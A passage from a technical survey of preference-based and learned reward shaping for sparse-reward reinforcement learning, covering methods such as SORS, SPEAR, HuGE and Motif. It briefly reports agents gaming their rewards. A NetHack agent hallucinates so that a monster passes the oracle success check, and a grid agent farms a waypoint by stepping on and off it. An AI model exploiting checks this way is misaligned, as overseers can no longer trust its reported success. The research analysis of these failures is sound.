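The judge's answers also train two small layers on top of the embedding model, so its later labels improve. Without this step, the success rate rose at first and then fell. A possible weakness is that a confidently wrong reward model can override a correct label.

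On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with at least 50% fewer queries to the judge. It needed about 64% fewer for pressing a button, 67% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. It needed even fewer queries when it reused the embedding layers from a related task, for example when it learned to open a drawer after training on opening a door. Across such transfers the reduction was between 75% and 90%, and in the best case ROVED needed 2,500 queries instead of 25,000.

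Ghosh and colleagues do not say who or what answered the questions in these experiments. It was presumably the usual scripted teacher, which could compare failures using a dense reward. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge on a smaller set of tasks, where ROVED matched or outperformed RL-VLM-F with 10,000 preferences from Gemini instead of 20,000. Those results are more relevant to sparse reward because Gemini's answers did not depend on the benchmark's reward.

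### SPEAR: asking questions the model can answer

Lee and colleagues found that the most useful questions on the four-legged robot were the ones the reward model was most uncertain about, even though the teacher that could declare ties did so more often for these pairs of clips. A scripted teacher can always answer such questions by adding up rewards, but a vision-language model often can't, because the two clips may look almost the same.

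*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by predicting whether the model will answer. It trains a small network on the model's past responses, using visual differences between the clips as input. It then scores each pair by multiplying the predicted chance of an answer by the information the answer is expected to provide. For example, a pair that would provide 0.6 bits but has a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.12, while a pair that would provide 0.3 bits and has an 80% chance scores 0.24, so SPEAR favours the second. It also spreads each batch of questions over different stages of the task.

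Wu and colleagues found that, with RL-VLM-F's original prompt, the model's answers depended partly on the order of the clips, often favouring the later one, and that the model sometimes attributed details of one clip to the other. SPEAR's prompts therefore have the model analyse each clip separately before comparing them, and encourage it to abstain if it sees no clear difference. Wu and colleagues report that the model abstained less often and answered more accurately on pairs with clearer visual differences.

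Choosing better questions doesn't help if all the agent's attempts are aimless, so SPEAR first has the vision-language model write a rough reward program based on measurable distances, following an earlier method called Text2Reward. The agent trains on this program until its return stops improving, then switches to the reward learned from preferences. The table compares success rates on six Meta-World tasks.

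| Task | Text2Reward | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 17.0% | 11.3% | 87.0% |
| Close a drawer | 79.2% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Press a button from above | 22.3% | 12.9% | 58.2% |
| Soccer | 6.5% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| Close a door | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Open a window | 54.1% | 81.1% | 94.3% |
| Average | 46.4% | 65.3% | 88.2% |

The paper's abstract gives SPEAR's average as 88.9%, slightly higher than the average of its results on the six tasks. Opening the drawer and pressing the button account for almost nine tenths of SPEAR's advantage over RL-VLM-F. On both tasks, SPEAR did far better than the written reward program alone, so the preferences helped. SPEAR also learned three tasks on a real Mobile ALOHA robot without training in simulation first.

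RL-VLM-F's low score for opening the drawer may not be typical. In Katkuri and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, RL-VLM-F succeeded 92% of the time on Meta-World's drawer-opening task. The two studies differed in more than one respect, but the gap suggests that results with an AI judge depend heavily on the model and the training setup. A newer model might remove much of SPEAR's advantage on that task, even if the system chose its questions the same way.

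## Can a sparse reward supply its own rankings?

Any reward function can rank trajectories by their returns, so a sparse reward can take the place of a human or AI judge. In 2021, Memarian and colleagues used this idea in a method called SORS (Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping). SORS has the same information as an ordinary learning algorithm, but it uses a reward model to spread that information over individual steps, which is meant to help the agent learn faster.

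### How SORS works

1. A random policy acts for 2,000 steps, and the program stores its trajectories.
2. The program draws pairs of stored trajectories and labels the one with the higher sparse return as better.
3. Four reward networks train on these labels with the same pairwise loss as T-REX, and the program averages their outputs.
4. The agent trains on this average instead of the sparse reward, and the program stores the new trajectories.
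5. After every 1,000 steps in the environment, the networks get another 100 updates, each on ten pairs.

The sparse reward therefore affects the agent only through the labels. Memarian and colleagues could have used the learned reward as a potential instead, which would have preserved the optimal policies. They decided against it because adding a potential has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of future return, and these changes can wear off during training. Replacing the reward has a lasting effect, but it no longer guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same.

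### The test used delayed rewards

Memarian and colleagues tested SORS on six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid. These tasks normally give a reward at every step. The researchers instead gave the total every 20 steps, or at the end of the episode if that came first. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, with SORS, with the delayed reward, and with the original dense reward. Each version ran five times per robot, for a million steps.

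SORS learned faster than SAC trained on the delayed reward on all six robots. It also kept pace with SAC trained on the dense reward on every robot except HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, it ended with a better policy than SAC learned from the dense reward, so a hand-written dense reward isn't always the best one to learn from.

The delayed-reward baseline may have had an extra handicap. Judging by their size (eight numbers for Swimmer), the robots' observations didn't include the time since the last reward, so the same action in the same state could bring either no reward or 20 steps' worth. This matters less to SORS because it compares totals over trajectories. Some of SORS's advantage might disappear if the baseline could observe that time.

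The delayed rewards also made ranking easy. A 1,000-step episode contains 50 rewards, and two robots acting at random will almost always get different totals because one moves slightly further or falls slightly later. SORS can therefore rank nearly every pair from the first 2,000 random steps. With a success-only reward, those steps might contain no successes, leaving SORS nothing to rank.

### An equivalent reward cannot be dense

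Memarian and colleagues justify replacing the reward by proving that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies. They acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions. They don't mention a further problem, which is that their definition of equivalence covers trajectories of every length, so no dense reward function can be equivalent to a success-only one. Let r be 1 for a step into the goal and 0 for any other step, and let r′ be an equivalent reward function.

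1. Any two single steps that miss the goal both return 0 under r, so they tie. They must also tie under r′, so r′ gives every such step the same reward, c.
2. Two of these steps in a row also return 0 under r, so they tie with one step. Under r′ this requires c + γc = c, so c = 0 for any positive γ.
3. All single steps into the goal tie with each other and rank above the rest, so r′ gives them all the same positive reward.

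The only equivalent rewards are therefore the positive multiples of r. If the definition covered only trajectories of equal length, c could be any number, but a reward that is the same for every failing step still wouldn't guide the agent.

The same argument applies to delayed reward. Any clip that ends before the first reward is delivered has a return of 0, whatever the robot did in it. Therefore, even MuJoCo's original dense reward is not equivalent to its delayed version.

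The theorem's proof relies on a weaker condition than the definition, since it only compares trajectories that start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. Potential-based shaping meets this condition if the potential is zero at the end of the episode, so dense rewards are still possible. But every such potential meets the condition, so the ranking can't be used to choose a useful one.

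SORS's reward is dense because SORS learns it from a limited set of trajectories. In the three corridor attempts from earlier, A succeeds in eight steps, B fetches the key but wastes 15 steps pushing against the end wall, and C never gets the key. The success-only reward ranks A first and ties B with C. A reward model can reproduce this ranking exactly, without discounting, by giving 0.1 to each of A's eight steps, −1/30 to each push against the wall and 0 to everything else. A totals 0.8, and B and C both total 0. An agent trained on this reward gets useful feedback from its first step towards the key.

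A model that gives 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else fits the three attempts equally well. Which solution training finds depends on the network, the data and how gradient descent assigns credit, and the theorem doesn't cover any of these.

### Ties before the first success

In SORS's loss, the label is 1 if the first trajectory's return is less than or equal to the second's, so a tie counts as a win for the second trajectory. If the program draws tied pairs in both orders equally often, these labels average to 0.5, the usual label for a tie.

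Before the first success, every pair is a tie, so training pushes the reward model towards giving all failures the same return. Until the model does so, its outputs reflect its random starting weights and the order in which the program sampled the pairs. The agent trains on these outputs because SORS has replaced the real reward with them.

In the corridor this stage would be short, because two thousand random steps make about 100 episodes, around a dozen of which succeed. In the corridor ten times as long, a random agent succeeds less than once in a million episodes, so the stage might never end. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise notes that SORS could fail in extremely sparse environments because the agent may never obtain a trajectory with any reward. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that methods of this kind have few labelled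 examples to learn from if non-zero rewards are rare.

### SORS for several agents

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) extends SORS to environments with several agents. The best policy for one agent then depends on what the others do, so the usual aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Abboud and Gal fix every policy but one, which leaves the remaining agent with an ordinary single-agent task. Memarian and colleagues' theorem implies that an equivalent reward doesn't change that agent's best policies. If this is true for every agent, the Nash equilibria stay the same too.

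The proof treats the other agents' actions as predictable, but the agents in the experiments choose their actions partly at random. The order of the returns then doesn't determine the best choice, as in the chess example. The problem with ties also remains.

In the experiments, 8, 16 or 32 agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles, and each got a new goal whenever it reached the old one. An agent received a reward of 0.01 for each waypoint it reached on a planned route. Abboud and Gal compared ARMS against two alternatives, no shaping and a hand-written potential based on distance, using ten runs per setting. With 16 agents and immediate rewards, ARMS had no advantage. When they delivered the rewards only every 10, 20 or 30 steps, ARMS generally outperformed both alternatives, most clearly with the longer delays.

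ARMS did so despite poor labels. It compared clips of 16 steps. If the clips started at random times, about a fifth of them would contain no reward when rewards were delayed by 20 steps, and almost half would contain none when the delay was 30 steps. Other clips would include a reward that the agent had partly earned before the clip began.

ARMS also had a characteristic failure in which an agent could collect a small reward half the time by repeatedly stepping on and off a waypoint. When the agents explored too little, this behaviour filled the stored data and left the reward model with few examples of anything better. Making the agents act more randomly reduced the problem.

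### Learning from wins and losses

*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) tests the idea on a harder kind of feedback. Its method, IMAP, trains teams in SMACv2, a set of battles based on StarCraft II, where the only reward is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. IMAP ranks finished episodes by outcome and discards ties, so its reward model trains only on pairs of a win and a loss. This avoids training the model to score all failures alike, but the model still gets no labels until the team has won at least once.

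IMAP also has to divide credit among the agents. For each agent it learns a function q, which scores an action in the agent's current situation, and a function v, which scores a situation. The agent's reward for a step is q for the action it took minus γ times v for the situation that followed. The team's reward is a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, and the pairwise loss compares its discounted totals over whole episodes. In one version all the agents learn from the team's reward, and in the other each agent learns from its own part.

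Bui and colleagues compared both versions with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO. They trained MAPPO either directly on the final outcome or on an ordinary reward model fitted to the same kind of ranking. They also tested teams in which each agent controls part of a MuJoCo robot and the total reward arrives only at the end of the episode. The table shows averages over five runs of ten million steps.

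| Method | Win rate, average of nine battles | Win rate, Protoss five against five | Hopper return | HalfCheetah return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO on the final outcome | 9.8% | 0% | 189 | 1,824 |
| MAPPO with an ordinary reward model | 22.3% | 27.0% | 296 | 2,479 |
| IMAP, team reward | 30.6% | 43.5% | 296 | 3,329 |
| IMAP, separate rewards | 32.5% | 44.0% | 361 | 3,854 |

The ordinary reward model is the closest of these to SORS, and it more than doubled the average win rate. On the Protoss battle, MAPPO never learned to win from the outcome alone, although the teams that learned from rankings must have won occasionally early on to have anything to rank. Part of the benefit may come from storing finished episodes, which lets the ranking methods reuse a rare win many times, while MAPPO discards each batch of experience after using it. Pignatelli and colleagues' survey found such reuse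 helpful in itself.

Most of IMAP's further gain in the battles came from the form of its reward model. Giving each agent its own reward added only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points per battle, though it helped more on the robots. On held-out pairs from Hopper, IMAP's reward model ordered 89% correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary one. Bui and colleagues caution that a model may order episodes well but still be wrong about how much better one is than another.

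### Rewarding steps that resemble past successes

With only successes and failures to compare, a program can train a classifier instead of ranking pairs. Tsao and colleagues do this with *success visitation matching*, which gives the agent the reward

r(s, a) = success reward + λ · clip(ln(w⁺/w⁻)).

Here w⁺ is the fraction of past successes that included this state and action at this point in the episode, and w⁻ is the same fraction for failures. If 60% of successes and 20% of failures included a step, the logarithm is ln 3, or about 1.1, and with λ = 0.05 the agent earns a bonus of 0.055. The clip limits the logarithm to between −β and β, so that a step seen only in failures doesn't get an infinite penalty. Counting is impossible with camera images, so in practice a classifier estimates the ratio.

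Tsao and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment, any policy that is optimal for this reward is also optimal for the success reward. A state is *live* if the agent can still succeed in the time left, and *dead* otherwise. In the corridor, cell 5 without the key is dead when only nine steps remain. No past success can have passed through a dead state, so every step from a dead state earns the minimum, −λβ. An agent that stays in live states until it succeeds earns at least −λβ per step, plus 1 for the success. Succeeding therefore always earns more than entering a dead state, whatever bonuses the live states have.

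This guarantee is weaker than total order equivalence, which is why the reward can be dense. It covers only the best policies, so failures no longer have to tie, and a failure that closely resembles past successes can rank above one that doesn't. The guarantee also works in only one direction, because the new reward may favour some of the policies that always succeed in time over others, while the success reward treats them all as equally good.

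The theorem doesn't cover environments where chance matters, because a step that once led to success may not do so again. It also can't help before the first success because, with no successes to count, every step gets the same minimum reward.

Tsao and colleagues avoid that stage by starting from pretrained robot policies. Before any reinforcement learning, these policies' success rates on 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark ranged from 1% to 55% and averaged 21%. Each training run began with 20 attempts by the pretrained policy. On the hardest task, those attempts had about a one in five chance of including a success.

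These experiments also tested SORS with a true success-only reward, but their version added the learned reward to the success reward instead of replacing it. Success visitation matching learned faster and reached higher success rates than SORS and the other shaping methods, with final rates consistently above 80%. On three tasks from RoboCasa, another kitchen benchmark, it reached about 90%, while the other methods didn't improve on the pretrained policy. Each simulated result averages three runs.

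One likely reason is that SORS spends most of its updates on ties between failures when the agent rarely succeeds, while Tsao and colleagues' classifier trains on successes and failures equally often. When they drew examples in proportion to how often each occurred, the average results changed only slightly, but equal sampling was essential on three of the seven tasks in one kitchen.

The failures are useful too. In another test, the researchers mixed successful episodes into the classifier's negative examples, which weakened the penalty for behaving like a failed attempt. The more successful episodes they mixed in, the more slowly the agent learned.

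On a real robot arm, success visitation matching reached over 80% success on three tasks: putting toy corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the success reward alone, the arm made no progress on the first two.

Success visitation matching had no advantage over imitation when the agent started from scratch. On two simulated tasks with 200 human demonstrations, it did much better than the success reward alone, but no better than GAIL, an older method that rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrations and ignores the success reward. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the advantage disappeared because the agent started with a success rate of zero, so both methods learned from nearly the same examples.

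### Ranking moments by time

A successful attempt also contains its own ranking, because later moments are usually closer to success than earlier ones. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of frames from the same video and labels the later frame as better. A single video of 100 frames gives 4,950 pairs, none of them tied. The robot then receives more reward in states that look like late stages of the task. The videos don't have to record which actions the demonstrator took.

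This ranking is reliable only in situations that appear in the videos. In a simple maze with 20 demonstrations, the reward model gave high scores to places the demonstrator had never visited, and an agent that moved towards higher scores would not always have reached the goal. Yang and colleagues therefore added a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's states from the agent's. Its output enters the reward as the logarithm of a ratio, much as in success visitation matching, and lowers the reward in unfamiliar places.

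On eight simulated Meta-World tasks, with three runs each, Rank2Reward clearly outperformed the other methods on four. A method that matches whole trajectories did better on pushing an object and opening a door. On a real robot arm, Rank2Reward learned all six tasks, each in under two hours of practice. GAIL failed to learn three of them, and on a sweeping task it left 60% of the objects on the table, while Rank2Reward left none.

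A model trained on time order can also learn habits that have nothing to do with the task. Krack and colleagues show an example in which an expert robot moves away from the object it has to close before closing it. A model trained on the order of the frames would treat moving away as progress. Their model, Rewarding DINO, avoids this by learning from a simulator's dense reward instead of time order, and its training data include both random and expert behaviour.

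They also use the model more cautiously than SORS uses its learned reward. The agent keeps the success reward, and they add potential-based shaping with the model's output as the potential. They trained PPO from scratch on eight Meta-World tasks for up to a million steps. Agents solved some tasks, such as closing a window, with the success reward alone, but most tasks required either the simulator's dense reward or the model's shaping. None of the rewards was enough for the assembly task. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't strictly apply, because a camera image may not show everything that matters about the state.

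*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) still learns from time order, but it predicts how far apart two frames are as well as which comes first. In a 101-frame video, the distance from frame 20 to frame 50 is +0.3, and the reverse distance is −0.3. The agent's reward for a step is the predicted distance from the frame before it to the frame after it, plus a bonus for success. Moving forward and then back earns roughly nothing, as it would with a potential.

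The reversed pairs also show things going wrong, which expert videos otherwise lack. When Liu and colleagues removed them, performance fell sharply on two tasks where the robot often fails to grasp an object, because the model scored failed grasps as partial progress.

With 100 expert videos per task, TimeRewarder achieved nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks within 200,000 steps, averaged over eight runs. It also learned faster and ended with a higher success rate than Rank2Reward on nine tasks, and it outperformed Meta-World's own hand-written dense reward on nine. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand-written rewards give too little feedback before the robot touches the object. In a separate test on three tasks, combining 20 videos of people with a single robot video worked much better than using either source alone.

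TimeRewarder has trouble with tasks that involve going back and forth. Suppose a robot's hand passes the same spot on its way to a drawer, four steps before the end, and again on its way back, one step before the end. If the two images look the same, the model can only predict the average, 2.5 steps from the end. The corridor has the same problem if the camera doesn't show whether the agent has the key, because the agent passes through cell 3 both before and after fetching it. Liu and colleagues propose giving the model several recent frames instead of one, so that it can tell the two visits apart.

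## How can comparisons guide an agent that has never succeeded?

Before an agent's first success, comparisons can help only if the judge can rank failed attempts. A judge who considers only whether each attempt succeeded will rate them all as tied.

In the longer corridor, where every distance and the time limit are multiplied by ten, an agent moving at random almost never reaches the goal. But the key is only 20 cells from the start, and the agent finds it within 200 steps in about 16% of episodes. In roughly a quarter of random pairs of attempts, therefore, only one finds the key. A judge who knows that the key matters can start teaching the agent with the first few questions. Once the agent fetches the key regularly, the judge can also rank its attempts by how far they get towards the door.

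Clips of most robots are harder to judge, because random joint movements mostly produce twitching. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) points out that an untrained agent sees little of its environment and does nothing coherent, so people have trouble judging its clips. The agent needs useful comparisons to improve, but it has to improve before it can produce clips worth comparing. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this problem by using demonstrations, which are often expensive to collect.

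### Exploring before the first question

PEBBLE has the agent look for variety before anyone judges it. During this stage, the reward for reaching a state s is

r(s) = ln ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖,

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state among those the agent has already stored. If that neighbour is 0.5 units away instead of 0.1, the reward is higher by ln 5, or about 1.6. As the agent fills in a region, the neighbours get closer and the reward falls, so the agent moves on. This approximately maximises the *entropy* of the visited states, a measure of how widely they are spread.

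After 10,000 steps of this exploration, the usual loop of comparisons and training begins. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched the same learning algorithm trained with the true reward. On the four-legged robot, leaving out the early exploration made learning slower and the final behaviour worse. Adding early exploration to a version of the 2017 method helped on two of the three robots.

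In these experiments, a scripted teacher compared the clips, and it can compare similar clips without error. People find similar clips harder to judge, so early exploration, which makes the clips more varied, may help them more than the results suggest. In a small demonstration with human judges, PEBBLE taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues used 900 in 2017. PEBBLE also reuses old experience more efficiently, so exploration probably accounts for only part of that difference.

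### Exploring where the reward models disagree

PEBBLE's search for variety ends when the questions begin. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep exploring during training with a method called RUNE. They train three reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting weights, and give the agent

r(s, a) = mean of the three predictions + β · standard deviation of the three predictions.

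If the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. With β at its starting value of 0.05, the bonus is 0.012. β then shrinks by a fixed percentage at each training step, so the agent gradually concentrates on the learned reward.

The reward models tend to disagree about behaviour that the comparisons haven't covered, so a state the agent has visited a thousand times can still earn a bonus if the judge has never compared anything like it. Visiting such states produces clips that provide new information for training the reward models.

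Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks, again with a scripted teacher. The table shows final success rates over five runs.

| Task | Full number of comparisons | PEBBLE, full number | PEBBLE, half | PEBBLE with RUNE, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 64% | 80% |
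| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Close a door | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Average | | 90% | 82% | 95% |

On average, RUNE did better with half the comparisons than PEBBLE did with all of them. But some of the gaps are due to a single run. PEBBLE's 80% success rate at closing the door had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what one complete failure and four complete successes would give. RUNE also learned faster than three bonuses that reward unfamiliar states regardless of the judge's answers, although all three improved on plain PEBBLE.

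The teacher again ranked clips by a dense reward. If it had ranked them only by success, RUNE's bonus would at first have been just another novelty bonus.

### Using comparisons only to choose where to explore

PEBBLE and RUNE still train the agent to maximise a reward fitted to the judge's answers, so wrong answers can teach it the wrong behaviour. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) observe in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that a reward function both defines what the agent should achieve and guides its exploration. Their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), uses comparisons only to guide exploration. It applies to tasks with a known goal state, such as a finished stack of blocks.

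1. A person sees two states the agent has reached, along with the goal, and says which is closer to the goal. "I don't know" is also allowed.
2. A network f(s, g) learns from these answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, to estimate how far state s is from goal g. Only the order matters, so the units are arbitrary.
3. The program picks one of the states the agent has already reached, called a *breadcrumb*, with probability proportional to exp(−α f(s, g)).
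4. The agent uses its current policy to head for the breadcrumb. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it explores at random from there.
5. The policy trains on everything the agent did, without using the person's answers.

(The printed loss in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make f largest near the goal, but the text and the sampling rule both treat f as a distance.)

Suppose the agent in the original corridor has reached cell 1 with the key, and cells 3 and 5 without it. These states are 6, 8 and 10 steps from success. If f has learned values of 3, 4 and 5 and α is 1, the program picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A larger α makes the program rely more on the judge. With α at 0 it would pick each state equally often, and with α at 3 it would pick the first 95% of the time.

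The last step relies on *hindsight relabelling*. If the agent fetches the key and ends in cell 4, it has failed to reach cell 7, but it has found one way to reach cell 4 with the key. The program relabels that state as the goal and trains the policy to imitate the actions that led there. It does the same for the other states along the way, so each failure provides many examples of how to reach a state. Relabelling guarantees only that the route worked. The agent may have wandered on its way to cell 4, so Torne and colleagues go too far when they describe the relabelled actions as optimal.

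### How HuGE performed

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on two navigation tasks and four robot-arm tasks. In the kitchen task, the arm has to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in that order. A program answered the comparisons using a hand-written distance function. The table shows each method's final distance from the goal, averaged over four runs. Lower is better, and units differ between tasks.

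| Task | HuGE | PPO on a reward learned from comparisons | PPO on the hand-written dense reward | Relabelling without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

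HuGE did far better than relabelling alone, so the comparisons helped exploration. The contrast with the learned reward is harder to interpret, because the two methods also used different learning algorithms. On the two building tasks, PPO failed even with the hand-written reward that the program used to answer the comparisons, so errors in the learned reward can't be the main explanation. The four-rooms and maze tasks are better evidence against the learned reward, since PPO did well there with the hand-written reward but poorly with the learned one.

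For the kitchen task, the researchers also collected 2,678 labels from 109 volunteers in 13 countries, an average of about 25 each. Most volunteers were acquaintances of the research team, and a typical session took around two minutes. HuGE did better with these labels than with the program's labels or with 1,670 labels from four people, although the larger number of labels could explain the second difference.

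A single judge gave a real robot arm about 130 labels for a pick-and-place task and 150 for drawing the letter U. The robot practised for 20 to 30 hours on the first task and about six on the second. Both policies began by imitating five imperfect demonstrations, so neither started from scratch.

In the four rooms, fitting f also required 40% to 59% fewer labels than having the person choose the breadcrumb directly, depending on how often the program asked. The fitted score can rank new states between questions, whereas a person's choice soon goes out of date.

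### Does bad feedback only slow learning?

Torne and colleagues argue that wrong or missing feedback makes exploration less efficient but doesn't stop the policy from eventually reaching an optimal solution. They tested this in the four rooms by adding random noise to the distances the program used to answer. With more noise, the agent took more steps to succeed, but it still succeeded.

Random noise is a mild test, however. The start is about 1.6 units from the goal, and the centres of neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart. If each distance has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the program's answer is correct 87% of the time when the true distances differ by 1.6, and 64% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Because most answers are right, the fitted score still points towards the goal if there are enough of them. In another test, which made the feedback incomplete but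 not misleading, the researchers stopped updating f when the agent had reached only the second room. The agent still found the goal, but more slowly.

A judge who makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous. Suppose the judge doesn't know about the key and always prefers the state nearer to cell 7. If f learns the distance to cell 7, its value is 2 for an agent at the locked door and 6 for an agent in cell 1 with the key. With α at 1, the program picks the door state e⁴ times as often as the key state, or about 55 times. In the corridor ten times as long, with f measured the same way, the ratio is e⁴⁰, which is more than 10¹⁷. The chance of exploring from the key state is never zero, so the agent would eventually succeed in principle, but no experiment could run long enough.

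A simple safeguard would be to pick a fixed share of the breadcrumbs, say one in ten, at random instead of by the judge's comparisons. Then even if the judge were consistently wrong, a tenth of the exploration would not depend on it.

HuGE still has an advantage over training on the learned reward. If the agent succeeds by chance, relabelling turns that attempt into training data for the actual goal, and the judge's wrong comparisons never enter the policy's loss. The claim that bad feedback only slows learning is therefore reasonable when the judge makes occasional errors, but misleading when the judge misunderstands how the task works.

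*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) also separates exploration from policy training, but uses uncertainty to guide a search through possible behaviour. It criticises the usual novelty bonuses because the reward keeps changing, so the agent has to retrain constantly. The same objection applies to PEBBLE's early exploration and to RUNE.

### A language model that ranks game messages

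People can rank failures because they know things about the world that the agent doesn't, such as what keys are for. Language models have learned much of this from text. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to guide an agent in NetHack, a dungeon game with very long episodes and a new map each time. The game displays a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, for example when the player kills a monster or walks into a wall.

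The language model, Llama 2, compared 500,000 pairs of observations from recorded games, using only their messages. For each pair it said which message suggested better play, or that neither did. A reward model then learned to score single messages with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating "neither" as a tie. The agent doesn't receive the score m directly. It receives

m / N³ if m is at least the median score, and 0 otherwise,

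where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message with a score of 1.6 therefore earns 1.6 the first time, 0.2 the second and 0.06 the third. The threshold discards the lower half of the scores to reduce noise. The count matters more, because without it the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing items that it had no way to use.

The agent trains on a weighted sum of this reward and the game's own reward. The message "The door opens." is among the highest-scoring, although opening a door achieves nothing by itself. The language model ranks it highly because of what may lie behind the door, much as human judges consider what could happen after a clip ends.

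Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on four sparse tasks, each with a single reward of 50. Three required the agent to reach the second, third and fourth levels of the dungeon, respectively. On the second-level task, Motif learned faster than random network distillation, a standard novelty bonus, but ended with a lower success rate. On the third- and fourth-level tasks, agents trained on the game's reward never succeeded, with or without that bonus. Motif made substantial progress on these tasks using only the language model's preferences, and more when it added the game's reward.

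The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. Motif succeeded about 30% of the time, but the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then left other monsters alone until one looked like the oracle, which the success check accepted. Training on the game's reward alone didn't produce this trick. With Motif's reward, the agent had learned to survive long enough to discover it.

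When the researchers stopped counting successes that happened while the agent was hallucinating, Motif still found the real oracle, but less often. With only the language model's reward, Motif did only slightly better than the other methods. The prompt's wording also affected what the agent learned. After the researchers rephrased the prompt without meaning to change its content, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon as intended.

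### Learning without a dataset from a better player

Motif needs recorded games that are varied enough to compare. Klissarov and colleagues collected theirs from agents trained on the game's score, a fairly dense reward, for up to a billion steps. The recordings included messages that an agent trained only on the sparse task might never have seen, although they contained no actions or rewards.

The recordings didn't have to show especially good play. Removing all episodes that scored above 700 points barely affected Motif's performance. Performance collapsed when the limit was 400, but that limit also left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so the cause could have been either weaker play or less data.

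*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for recordings. Its system, ONI, sends messages from the agent's own play to a language model and updates the reward while the agent plays. The game runs at up to 30,000 steps per second, far faster than the language model can respond. Over two billion steps, the model labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly one for every 2,500 steps.

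ONI matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, where it still did well. Training on the game's reward alone failed completely on all the sparse tasks. ONI's results are stronger evidence than Motif's that a language model can guide an agent that has never succeeded, because ONI did not use a dense reward.

But ONI doesn't show that the guidance has to come from comparisons. Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of feedback:

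- The model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the program stores the labels in a table.
- A classifier learns from the same labels, so it can also score new messages.
- The model compares pairs of messages, as in Motif.

The comparisons did not significantly improve on the classifier, and even the table performed nearly as well. The researchers suggest that the early part of NetHack produces too few different messages for finer distinctions to matter. When they kept only 1% of the labels, the table's performance dropped sharply but the classifier's did not.

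The tasks may not require much judgement, because a simpler method that based rewards on how closely messages resembled a written goal did about as well as ONI. The simpler method failed only when the goals became more complex, producing almost the same behaviour for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" as for the reverse.

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) uses preferences to learn a separate reward for each of five skills instead of a single reward. A person describes the skills, such as finding stairs down or trading with shopkeepers, and a language model makes the comparisons. Messages alone didn't provide enough context to tell the skills apart, so the model also received some of the player's statistics and a summary of what had changed over the last 100 steps. A language model then writes code that decides when each skill should start and stop.

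For a new task, the language model writes another program that combines the existing skills, with no further training. This worked better than methods trained specifically for each task when the tasks involved reaching particular places, dealing with particular characters or doing several things in sequence. The agent can therefore attempt a task on which it has never earned a reward, provided someone has already described the skills the task requires. However, the observations for the comparisons came from an earlier Motif agent and from recorded human games, so MaestroMotif again depends on existing play, which ONI had made unnecessary.

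## How do learned rewards fail once a policy is trained on them?

A reward model can reproduce every comparison it was trained on and still lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. The simplest cause is an error that adds the same amount to the reward at every step.

### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

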